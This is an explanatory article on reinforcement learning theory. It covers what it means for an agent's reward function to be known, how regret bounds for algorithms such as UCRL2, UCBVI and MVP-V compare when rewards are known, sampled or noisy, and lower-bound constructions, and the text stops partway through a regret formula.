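# Reinforcement learning with known and unknown reward functions

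## What it means for a reward function to be known

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. An agent is any program that chooses actions step by step, such as a game player, a robot controller or a system that picks which advertisement to show. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. At the start it may not know where its actions lead, what reward they will bring, or both.

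Researchers who prove theorems about such agents often assume that the reward is known, which removes the second kind of ignorance. This assumption only shortens the proof in some problems, but it removes the hardest part of the task in others. Determining which case applies requires specifying exactly what the agent knows and which quantity "reward" refers to.

### A weekend as a Markov decision process

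The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the mean reward for that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

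The textbook section *Decision Processes* gives a small example in which Sam is either healthy or sick each weekend and decides whether to party or relax. Sam enjoys partying more than relaxing in either state, but partying makes sickness more likely.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 | 35.10 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.70 | 35.71 |
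| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.50 | 23.81 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.10 | 22.00 |

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, so Sam has four to choose from. To compare them, the example uses a discount factor $\gamma = 0.8$: a reward one weekend away counts for 0.8 of its size, a reward two weekends away for 0.64, and so on. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

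$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. One way to solve the equation is to guess that both values are zero, compute the right-hand side, put the results back in and repeat. The first pass gives 10 for healthy and 2 for sick, the second gives 16.08 and 4.8, and the values eventually settle at 35.71 and 23.81. The last column of the table shows the value of each action if Sam acts optimally afterwards. Sam should party when healthy and rest when sick.

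A small error in the rewards can change which option is better. For a healthy Sam, the two options differ by only 0.61, so staying in would be better if relaxing were worth 8 instead of 7. Someone who knows the reward function can work this out on paper, but someone who doesn't has to learn it by trying the options over several weekends.

Many theorems assume no discounting and divide time into episodes of a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon. The agent starts afresh after each episode. The best action can then depend on how many steps remain. If Sam is sick with one weekend left, he should party, because partying earns 2 and resting earns 0. With two weekends left, he should rest, because the expected total is 6 if he rests first and 4.8 if he parties first.

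### Regret and sample complexity

Regret measures what the agent loses while it learns. If it follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ and every episode starts in state $s_1$, its regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \big],$$

where $V^{\pi_k}$ is the value of following $\pi_k$. When regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Sample complexity ignores those losses. It is the number of steps or episodes the agent needs before it can name, with high probability, a policy whose value lies within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best. Regret is the natural measure for a car learning on public roads, and sample complexity for one learning in a simulator, where crashes cost nothing.

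The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works mainly with sample complexity and notes that, under suitable conditions, a regret guarantee yields a sample-complexity guarantee. *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument. If regret over $n$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{n}$, a policy drawn at random from the $n$ that the agent used loses about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on average, so about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for error $\varepsilon$. Converting a sample-complexity guarantee into a regret guarantee gives a weaker rate. An agent that explores for $m$ episodes and then commits to its best guess can lose order $m$ while exploring and order $n/\sqrt{m}$ afterwards. The total is smallest when $m \approx n^{2/3}$, which leaves regret of order $n^{2/3}$, well above $\sqrt{n}$.

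### The function, the sample and the total

People use "the reward" for at least three things. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a recycling robot that earns 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The average number of cans it collects when it searches on a full battery is a value of the reward function. If it collects two cans on one search, that 2 is a reward sample. The number of cans it collects in a day, minus 3 for each rescue, is the total reward over the episode, called the return.

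In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) formally defines the reward function as the mean of the probability distribution from which the environment draws the reward sample. Adding the samples gives the total, but no one can recover the samples from the total. For example, a full bin at the end of the day shows the total but not which corridor the cans came from.

Value depends on the transitions and the policy as well as the reward function, so an agent can know every reward exactly and still not know what to do. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* compares this to a Rubik's cube, which a person may completely understand without being able to solve.

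### Kinds of access

A reward function is known, in the strict sense, when the agent can evaluate it at any state and action without visiting that state or taking that action. Theorists and engineers also work with several weaker forms of access.

| What the agent gets | What this amounts to | A concrete system |
|---|---|---|
| The formula (known reward) | The agent can compute the reward of any state and action, visited or not | An office robot whose software contains the rule "1 point for delivering coffee without breaking a decoration" |
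| A sample at each visited state and action (sampled reward) | One number for the action just taken, and nothing about the alternatives | An advertising system that registers whether the user clicked on the ad it showed |
| The formula, but only after exploration | The agent gathers data with no reward in view, then receives the function and plans | A warehouse robot that maps a new building before anyone assigns it deliveries |
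| Samples that are sometimes hidden (hidden reward) | Every reward counts towards the goal, but the agent does not see all of them | A household robot whose owner rates its work only when at home |
| Totals or comparisons only | One score or verdict for a whole episode, or a choice between two episodes | A self-driving car whose tester marks each complete trip good or bad |
| No reward data, only a person's behaviour | The agent has to infer what the person was trying to achieve | A driving program that learns from recordings of a skilled driver |

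The driving test in the fifth row comes from Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, who argue that judging a complete run of a self-driving car or robot is often easier than scoring every step.

These arrangements cannot all be ranked by how much information they give the agent. Some can: an agent with the formula for a deterministic reward can reproduce the samples, totals and comparisons for any run it has recorded, and an agent with samples can add them up into totals. But the warehouse robot and the advertising system cannot be ranked this way, because the robot eventually gets the exact reward function but cannot use rewards to decide which parts of the building to focus on, while the advertising system can concentrate on promising ads from the first day but only ever has estimates.

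The table describes the agent's knowledge, which may differ from the designer's. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that somebody has to program an artificial agent's rewards. Yet the agent usually receives this program as a black box that only returns a number for the current situation. Their coffee-delivery robot therefore belongs in the first row if the designer chooses to give it the code, and in the second row otherwise. The advertising system's designers, however, do not know how often people will click on a new ad either, so they have no formula to give the system.

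An agent can know how its reward is computed without being able to change that computation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation outside the agent because the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, and the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it.

### Randomness is a separate question

A reward is deterministic if the same action in the same state always gives the same number, and stochastic if the number varies. Because this distinction concerns the environment rather than the agent's information, either kind of reward can be known or unknown to the agent.

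*Open Problem* (2024), which studies learning with kernel methods that generalise between similar states, assumes for simplicity that the reward is deterministic and known. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also has deterministic rewards, but the agent learns the reward for an action only by taking it. In *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), "deterministic" refers to the transitions, meaning that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The rewards are random, and the agent does not know their means. The remaining case is a reward that is random but known, as in roulette, where a player can calculate the average payoff of a bet without being able to predict the next spin.

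The transitions may also be known or unknown. Course notes such as *The learning setup* (2024) contrast planning, where the decision maker knows both the transitions and the rewards, with learning, where both are unknown. Dong and colleagues observe that an agent may also know one but not the other. A courier with a complete street map but no information about traffic knows the transitions but not the rewards. A robot that knows it receives a reward of −1 for each step while it looks for the exit of an unfamiliar building has only the transitions left to learn.

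The two kinds of ignorance overlap when the reward depends on where the action leads, written $r(s,a,s')$. In *Decision Processes*, a robot moves on a grid and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the outer wall. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Next to a wall, away from the corners, heading for the wall has a mean reward of −0.7 and moving along it −0.1. A robot that knows the penalty for bumping but not these probabilities can't compute either mean, so it knows $r(s,a,s')$ but not the mean reward $r(s,a)$. For this reason, *The learning setup* treats the two forms as interchangeable in planning but not in learning. An assumption of known rewards is incomplete unless it specifies which form the agent knows.

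### When the mean can stand in for the reward

Most theorems mention only the mean $r(s,a)$, even when rewards are noisy. For an agent that maximises expected return this is exact. Write $S_t$, $A_t$ and $R_t$ for the state, action and reward sample at step $t$. Under any policy that chooses actions from the current state,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[R_t] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(S_t,A_t)\big].$$

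The first step holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. The second step averages out the noise in $R_t$ for a fixed state and action. Two MDPs with the same transitions and mean rewards therefore give every such policy the same value, and they share an optimal policy. Noise makes learning harder for an agent that has to estimate the means from samples, but it does not change which policy is best.

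Replacing a random reward with its mean fails when the goal involves risk. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a shop that can hold two units of a product. Placing an order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each sale brings in 8, and customers want zero, one or two units with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the shop is empty and orders two units, it spends 8 and takes in 0, 8 or 16, so it loses 8, breaks even or gains 8. The mean is zero. Using the mean as the reward leaves the expected return unchanged, but it removes the 1/4 chance of losing 8, which matters if that loss would bankrupt the owner.

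When risk matters, the agent also has to remember how much reward it has collected. Suppose it needs a total of 20 and has one step left, with a choice between a certain 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20. If it already has 10, it should take the certain 10, but if it has nothing, it can reach 20 only by gambling. The two options have the same mean, and the state of the world may be identical in both cases. This is why *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2024) adds the reward collected so far to the state. For such goals, knowing the mean of each reward is not enough, so a "known" stochastic reward has to be one whose distribution is known.

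*Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (2019) notes that a number of risk-sensitive methods accept only deterministic rewards, which tempts users to replace random rewards with their averages. Ma and Yu prove that users can instead safely enlarge the state to record the latest transition and the reward it produced. The reward is then a deterministic function of the state, and the return keeps its full distribution after a correction for the one-step delay. However, the state space becomes much larger. If the original model has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $J$ possible reward levels, the new one can need more than $S^2AJ$ states.

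This construction affects what "known" means in a theorem. In the enlarged model, the reward function is trivial, so any agent can have it from the start. However, the odds of each reward are now part of the transition function, and an agent that did not know them before still does not. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which concerns the worst outcomes for regret, assumes a known deterministic reward and an MDP with finitely many states. To put the shop's problem in that form without losing the risk, its owner would have to enlarge the state and then learn the demand for the product as part of the transitions.

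## Why learning the rewards is often the cheap part

Papers that assume known rewards often discuss the assumption in only one sentence. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) assume known rewards and add only that extending their algorithm to unknown, noisy rewards "poses no real difficulty". In *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, Agrawal and Jia (2017) make the assumption "only for simplicity of exposition", because they see unknown transitions as the main difficulty. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) make the same assumption for several reward functions at once and leave unknown rewards to an appendix.

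These remarks rest on the claim that when an agent has to learn both the rewards and the transitions, the transitions are much harder to learn. This is true for a large class of problems, but only under several conditions that the remarks mostly leave out.

### Counting the unknowns and weighing the errors

A tabular MDP has few enough states and actions that the agent can keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair. The reward function has one mean per pair, and the transition function has $S$ probabilities per pair, where $S$ is the number of states. With 20 states and 4 actions, the agent has to learn 80 mean rewards and 1,600 transition probabilities.

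Errors in reward estimates and transition estimates also have different consequences. If the agent overestimates an action's mean reward by 0.1, it overestimates the immediate reward by 0.1. If it overestimates the chance of reaching a good state by 0.1, it overvalues the action by 0.1 times the difference in value between that state and the one it would otherwise reach. When that difference is 10, the error is 1, which is the maximum reward for a single step if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

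The agent also needs no extra visits to collect reward data, because each time it takes an action in a state, it observes both the next state and a reward sample. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a good exploration strategy has to try every action many times in every state it can reach with reasonable probability. Those visits yield enough samples to learn the rewards as well, so Jin and colleagues conclude that learning the reward is "typically not the statistical barrier to efficient RL".

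The first two considerations matter little in small problems. Sam's weekend problem has only two states, so each transition distribution has a single unknown number. Being healthy is worth 11.9 more than being sick, so an error of 0.1 in the chance of staying healthy after a party changes the value of partying by $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 11.9 \approx 0.95$. Sam's rewards run from 0 to 10, and an error of a tenth of that range changes the value by 1. Not knowing the transitions matters about as much here as not knowing the rewards, because there are few states and the discount factor gives little weight to the distant future.

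### Optimism and the UCRL2 algorithm

An agent that knows the rewards still needs to explore. Suppose Sam knows every reward and every probability except the chance that he stays healthy if he parties while healthy. He parties once while healthy and falls sick. If he trusts this observation, he estimates the chance at zero, values partying at 27.5 and relaxing at 32.8, and never parties again. He therefore never discovers that the true chance is 0.7 and that the best policy is worth 35.7.

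An optimistic agent avoids this mistake by acting as if every uncertain quantity had its most favourable plausible value. After one bad weekend, it is still plausible that parties rarely make Sam sick, so an optimistic Sam goes again. He then either collects the reward or gathers evidence that parties make him sick more often than he assumed.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this principle into an algorithm called UCRL2. It does not assume known rewards, so it shows what each kind of ignorance costs. The agent acts in one long run without resets, and its regret is the shortfall against the best achievable average reward per step. UCRL2 repeats four steps:

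1. For each state and action, compute the average of the reward samples and the observed frequency of each next state.
2. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. Every MDP that fits inside all the intervals counts as plausible.
3. Find the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, and a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. Follow that policy until the number of visits to some state and action has doubled, then start again.

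Write $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ for the estimates and $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ for the rewards and transition probabilities of a candidate MDP. After $N$ visits to a state and action, at step $t$, the candidate is plausible if

$$|\tilde r-\hat r| \le \sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s'}|\tilde p(s')-\hat p(s')| \le \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the probability of failure the user will tolerate. Both widths shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, but the transition width has an extra factor of $\sqrt S$ because it covers the sum of $S$ separate errors.

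With $S=20$, $A=4$, $t=10^6$, $\delta=0.05$ and $N=10{,}000$, the reward width is about 0.09 and the transition width is about 0.73. This value of $N$ is realistic, since a million steps spread evenly over 80 state-action pairs would give each pair 12,500 visits.

UCRL2 plans with the best MDP that is plausible given these widths. It raises each reward to the top of its interval and shifts transition probability from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. A width of 0.73 lets it shift up to 0.36, because each shift counts twice in the sum, once where the probability leaves and once where it arrives.

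How much the shift matters depends on the diameter $D$, which is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values the agent calculates for any two states differ by at most $D$, because the agent could travel from the worse state to the better one in at most $D$ steps on average and lose at most 1 per step.

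| After 10,000 visits to one state and action | Rewards | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to estimate | 1 | 20 |
| Interval width | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Most that optimism can add to the action's value, with a diameter of 10 | 0.09 | 3.6 |

The transitions therefore contribute about 42 times as much optimism as the rewards. Ignoring the logarithms, the ratio is exactly $D\sqrt S$. The agent would need to visit this state-action pair well over 100,000 times to reduce the 3.6 to 1.

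The regret bound has the same ratio. When the agent acts on an optimistic estimate, it can lose roughly the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value, so the proof adds up the interval widths over all $T$ steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the reward intervals contribute a term of order $\sqrt{SAT}$ and the transition intervals a term of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$. Jaksch and colleagues merge the smaller term into the larger one to get $34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}$.

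This bound is very loose. With the numbers above, it exceeds $T$, the most the agent could lose, until about 4.7 billion steps have passed. So far we have compared two pessimistic estimates, and a sharper proof might shrink the transition term to the size of the reward term.

### How much of the gap survives a sharper proof

Azar and colleagues removed part of the gap. They observed that UCRL2 guards against errors in all $S$ transition probabilities, although the agent's plan uses them only to compute the average value of the next state. If the agent estimates that average accurately, errors in the individual probabilities can cancel out. This removes the extra factor of $\sqrt S$ from the main term of the regret, so most of the argument from counting unknowns no longer applies.

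The UCBVI algorithm works in episodes of $H$ steps. It computes values backwards from the end of the episode, using the observed transition frequencies, and adds an exploration bonus to the value of each action. In the simpler version, the bonus is roughly $H/\sqrt N$, because the value of the next state can range from 0 to $H$. The regret over $T$ steps is then of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$.

The refined version replaces $H$ with the estimated standard deviation of the next state's value. This helps because the value cannot vary widely at every step. The variances along an episode sum to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$. The average variance per step is therefore at most $H$, so the typical standard deviation is $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. The regret falls to order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ once $T$ is large enough.

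*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) gives a related improvement for agents that act without resets. Its version of UCRL2 has regret of order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. A robot that moves one cell at a time on a grid can end up in at most four places, however large the grid is, so each action has at most four unknown probabilities instead of $S$.

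Even with both improvements, the agent can still lose more by misjudging a transition than by misjudging a reward. In episodic problems, the remaining difference is a factor of $\sqrt H$, as the extra regret from adding unknown rewards to UCBVI shows.

### Extending a proof from known to sampled rewards

Tian, Qian and Sra (2020), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, write out the extension that other papers leave to the reader. When the agent knows the mean reward $R(s,a)$, the optimistic value of an action with $h$ steps already chosen or under way is

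$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H-h+1,\;\; R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,a)\Big\},$$

where $\bar V_{h+1}$ is the optimistic value of the next state, $b$ is the transition bonus and $H-h+1$ is the most the agent can still earn. When the agent only sees samples, Tian and colleagues replace $R(s,a)$ with the average $\hat R(s,a)$ of the samples and add a second bonus,

$$\beta(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{L}{2M}},$$

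where $M$ is the number of reward samples from that state and action, and $L$ is a logarithmic factor.

It remains to check that the estimate is still optimistic and that the added optimism doesn't add too much regret. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality guarantees that $\hat R + \beta$ is at least $R$ with high probability. At each step, the agent can lose at most about $2\beta$ more than before. The sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over the first $N$ visits to a pair is at most $2\sqrt N$, and the total over all $SA$ pairs is largest when the agent divides its $T$ steps equally among them. The extra regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithms.

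The simple version of UCBVI already has regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, and the refined version $\sqrt{HSAT}$. With a horizon of 100, the reward term is about a hundredth of the first and a tenth of the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. Unknown rewards pose "no real difficulty" in the sense that learning them adds relatively little to the regret bound.

Agrawal and Jia would make the extension differently, because their algorithm draws plausible transition probabilities at random instead of adding a bonus. They suggest doing the same for the rewards, using standard methods from problems with only one state. They note that their worst-case bounds carry over only if the rewards are bounded.

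### The best possible regret

Showing that the transitions are hard to learn requires a lower bound on regret, which limits what any algorithm can achieve. One algorithm's regret bound is not enough, since a better algorithm might exist. The minimax regret is the smallest regret that an algorithm can guarantee on the worst MDP of a given size.

Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ over $K$ episodes when the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. In the MDPs used for the proof, the agent begins in a waiting state and decides when to leave. It then moves down a tree of states to a leaf and picks an action, which sends it to a good or a bad state for the rest of the episode. Only the good state gives any reward, which is 1 per step late in the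 episode. Each combination of leaving time, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability 1/2, except for one combination, unknown to the agent, that has a slightly higher probability.

The agent faces about $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action, each with a payoff of order $H$. Choosing among $m$ options with payoffs between 0 and 1 has worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{mK}$ over $K$ episodes. Setting $m = HSA$ and multiplying by $H$ gives $H\sqrt{HSAK} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

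All the MDPs in this family have the same reward function, so knowing it gives an agent no information about the secret combination. The lower bound therefore holds even when rewards are known and noiseless. Jaksch and colleagues use a similar construction for their own lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Each state in it has a fixed reward of either 0 or 1, and a single action is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to a state with reward 1.

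For episodic problems, this makes precise the claim that assuming known rewards loses no generality. Having less information about the rewards cannot make learning easier, so the lower bound also applies when rewards are sampled. Sampling them adds only a smaller term to the upper bound, through the second bonus. The minimax regret therefore grows at the same rate in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. This result concerns the worst MDP of a given size. In an MDP with simple transitions, knowing the rewards may eliminate most of what the agent has to learn.

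UCBVI's guarantee reaches the optimal rate only after about $H^3S^3A$ steps, which is 32 million for 20 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves an upper bound that matches the lower bound for any number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the logarithms from the main term. Earlier versions of UCBVI use a bonus large enough to keep every estimate optimistic throughout learning, which costs a factor that grows with $\log K$. The new algorithm lets the logarithm in the bonus shrink as visits accumulate. Its estimates sometimes fall below the true values, and the proof limits how far such shortfalls spread from later steps to earlier ones. The expected regret is of order

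$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A(\log K)^2.$$

For large $K$, the first term dominates and matches the lower bound up to a constant. With 20 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10, however, the first term exceeds the second only after about 30 trillion episodes, ignoring constants.

Zamir and colleagues assume known, deterministic rewards, and at this level of precision the assumption makes some difference. When rewards can differ at each step of the episode, a standard reward bonus adds regret of order $\sqrt{H^2SAK\log K}$. This exceeds the main term once $\log K$ is larger than $H$, so the regret bound would again include a logarithmic factor. To avoid this, an extension to sampled rewards would need a reward bonus whose logarithm also shrinks. In practice the difference is negligible for long episodes. With a horizon of 20, for example, $\log K$ reaches $H$ only after nearly 500 million episodes.

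### When the argument fails

The reward intervals are narrow partly because each reward sample lies between 0 and 1. If a single sample could be as large as $B$ while the means stayed between 0 and 1, as with a machine that usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a jackpot, the reward interval in UCRL2 would have to be $B$ times as wide. The values of the states that the transitions lead to would stay the same. In the example with 20 states and a diameter of 10, a jackpot of about 42 makes the optimism about rewards equal to the optimism about transitions. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) proves that learning the rewards eventually becomes the harder part when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning they have no upper limit and produce extreme values fairly often.

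The argument that an agent gets reward data without extra exploration assumes that it sees a reward at every visit. A household robot whose owner rates only one action in a hundred has 100 reward samples after 10,000 visits. Its reward interval then extends about 0.88 on either side of the estimate, which barely narrows down a mean that lies between 0 and 1. If the owner never rates what the robot does in the basement, further visits there add no reward data. Timing also matters. Jin and colleagues show that an agent that receives the reward function only after exploring needs up to $S$ times as many episodes as one that has it from the start.

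An agent that already knows the transitions only has to learn the rewards. This is the case for the courier with the street map. It is also the case for a language model that writes a text word by word, since the next state is the text so far plus the new word. If a theorem assumes known rewards in such a setting, the agent has nothing left to learn and only has to plan.

Outside the tabular setting, the reward can be more complicated than the transitions. Tian and colleagues study factored MDPs, in which several components describe the state and each component depends on only a few others. In a home, for example, vacuuming the floor does not affect whether the table is clean. Their simpler algorithm has regret of order

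$$\sum_i H\sqrt{X_i T} + \sum_j \sqrt{Y_j T},$$

where $X_i$ is the number of combinations of conditions that can affect component $i$ of the state, and $Y_j$ is the number that can affect part $j$ of the reward. If the agent knows the rewards, the second sum disappears.

Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts describe the home, and that each fact changes according to three yes-or-no conditions. Every $X_i$ is then $2^3 = 8$, and with a horizon of 10 the first sum is about $566\sqrt T$. If the owner's satisfaction depends on all 20 facts in an arbitrary way, the robot has to learn the reward for $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations. The second sum is then $1{,}024\sqrt T$, almost twice the first. A robot that already knows the owner's formula avoids this second sum.

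In a bandit problem, however, the only difficulty is learning the rewards. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, named after a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different unknown average payoffs. Every action leads back to the same state, so there are no transitions to learn and no action affects which rewards are available later. The minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$, but an agent that knows the mean payoffs picks the best machine from the start and has no regret.

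Unknown rewards can also give rise to the lower bound in problems with many states. When the diameter is below 12, Jaksch and colleagues cannot use their usual lower-bound construction, so they let the agent move freely between states and place a bandit problem in each one, with a better action in only one state. The resulting lower bound, of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, would not hold for an agent that knew the rewards.

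An advertising system is close to this case if each user is a state and the choice of ad doesn't affect who visits next. The system only has to learn how likely each user is to click on each ad. If a theorem assumes these probabilities are known, the system can show every visitor the best ad from the start, leaving no learning problem to analyse.

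## Deterministic, noisy, heavy-tailed and adversarial rewards

How much an agent saves by knowing its rewards depends on how the rewards are generated. Suppose an agent must choose between two levers whose mean rewards differ by 0.1. If it knows both means, it can pick the better lever without pulling either. If it doesn't know them but knows that the rewards are deterministic, it needs one pull of each. If each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, it needs hundreds of pulls to tell which lever is better.

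Hoeffding's inequality gives the number. It limits how often the average $\hat\mu$ of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 strays from the mean $\mu$:

$$P\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge x\big)\le 2e^{-2nx^2}.$$

If both averages lie within 0.05 of their means, the better lever has the higher average. With $x=0.05$, each average is further than this from its mean with probability at most $2e^{-0.005n}$, so the chance that at least one is further is at most $4e^{-0.005n}$. This bound falls to 0.05 when $n=\ln(80)/0.005\approx 876.4$, so 877 pulls of each lever are enough for 95% confidence. An agent that only has to identify the better lever, without estimating each lever's mean reward, can apply the inequality directly to the difference between the averages, and 300 pulls of each are then enough.

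Both numbers grow with the inverse square of the gap. If the means differ by 0.01, the first calculation gives about 88,000 pulls of each lever, while deterministic rewards still require only one. But one pull is enough only if the agent knows in advance that the rewards are deterministic. Otherwise, a lever that gives a reward of 1 on the first pull might still have a low mean reward.

### Deterministic and stochastic MDPs

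The same contrast appears in problems with many states. Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, consider MDPs in which the total reward of an episode is at most 1 and the rewards and transitions follow the same rules at every step. If both are deterministic, the minimax regret is of order $SA$, however many episodes the agent plays. If they can be random, it is of order $\sqrt{SAK}$ over $K$ episodes, up to logarithms. With 20 states and 4 actions, $SA$ is 80, while $\sqrt{SAK}$ is about 894 after 10,000 episodes and 8,944 after a million.

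An optimistic agent achieves the deterministic rate by assuming that any action it has not yet tried in a state leads to the maximum total reward of 1. It then follows the path with the highest estimated total. If it has tried every action on that path before, it knows the path's exact total, and since its estimates are never too low, no other path has a higher one. Otherwise, it tries at least one new state-action pair. This happens in at most $SA$ episodes, the number of such pairs, and in each the agent earns at most 1 less than it would on the best path.

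An agent that knows the rewards can still incur this loss. For example, suppose a building has 20 rooms with 4 doors each, one of the 80 doors leads to a treasure worth 1, and the agent can open one door per episode. If the agent knows what the treasure is worth but not which door leads to it, it opens about 40 wrong doors on average. It does just as badly if it has a complete map of the building but doesn't know which door carries the reward. In a deterministic MDP, either kind of ignorance can therefore cause a loss of order $SA$ on its own.

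### How one algorithm attains both rates

An algorithm that assumes determinism can settle on a bad policy when there is noise, while one built for noise may explore far too much in a deterministic MDP. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms whose regret depends on how random the MDP is, but which don't need to know this in advance.

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, measured randomness by the most unpredictable single step:

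$$\mathbb{Q}^*=\max_{h,s,a}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(R_h(s,a)\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(V^*_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big].$$

Here $R_h(s,a)$ is the random reward at step $h$, and $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ is the best achievable value from the next state. The main term of the algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{H\mathbb{Q}^*SAK}$, which vanishes when the MDP is deterministic. The remaining regret is then within about a factor of $H$ of the best possible rate, up to logarithms.

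Multiplying $\mathbb{Q}^*$ by $H$ treats every step as if it were as random as the worst one. If an episode has 99 predictable steps and one coin flip for a reward of 1, then $\mathbb{Q}^*=1/4$ and $H\mathbb{Q}^*=25$, although the variance of the total reward is only 1/4. Zhou and colleagues replace this product with two other measures:

- $\mathrm{Var}^\Sigma_K$ adds up the variances, as defined inside the brackets above, of the steps that the agent actually takes over $K$ episodes.
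- $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the variance of an episode's total reward under the policy and starting state that make it largest.

Neither $\mathrm{Var}^\Sigma_K$ nor $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is always smaller than the other. In one of their examples, every action moves the agent to a random state, and each state has one action that gives a reward of $1/H$ while the rest give none. The optimal value is the same wherever the agent lands, so $\mathrm{Var}^\Sigma_K$ is zero. But if a policy makes a mistake in only one state, its total reward depends on whether the agent lands there, so $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is positive.

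In another example, the agent has a small probability $p$ of reaching a state where a coin flip determines whether the reward is 0 or 1, and otherwise earns nothing. An episode that reaches the coin flip contributes at least 1/4 to $\mathrm{Var}^\Sigma_K$, but $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is at most $p/2$ because few episodes reach it.

Their algorithm, MVP-V, estimates the rewards and transitions and, like UCRL2, makes a new plan whenever a visit count has doubled. After $n$ visits, it adds the exploration bonus

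$$4\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V(s'))\,\iota}{n}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(r)\,\iota}{n}}+\frac{21\,\iota}{n},$$

where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor and the hats mark variances estimated from the samples. If an action always leads to the same state and the same reward, both estimated variances are zero. Only the last term is left, and it shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Since the sum of $1/n$ over $N$ visits grows only like $\log N$, the total over all pairs is of order $SA$, up to logarithms.

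In general, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\min\{\mathrm{Var}^\Sigma_K,\;\mathrm{Var}^*K\}\,SA}+\Gamma SA,$$
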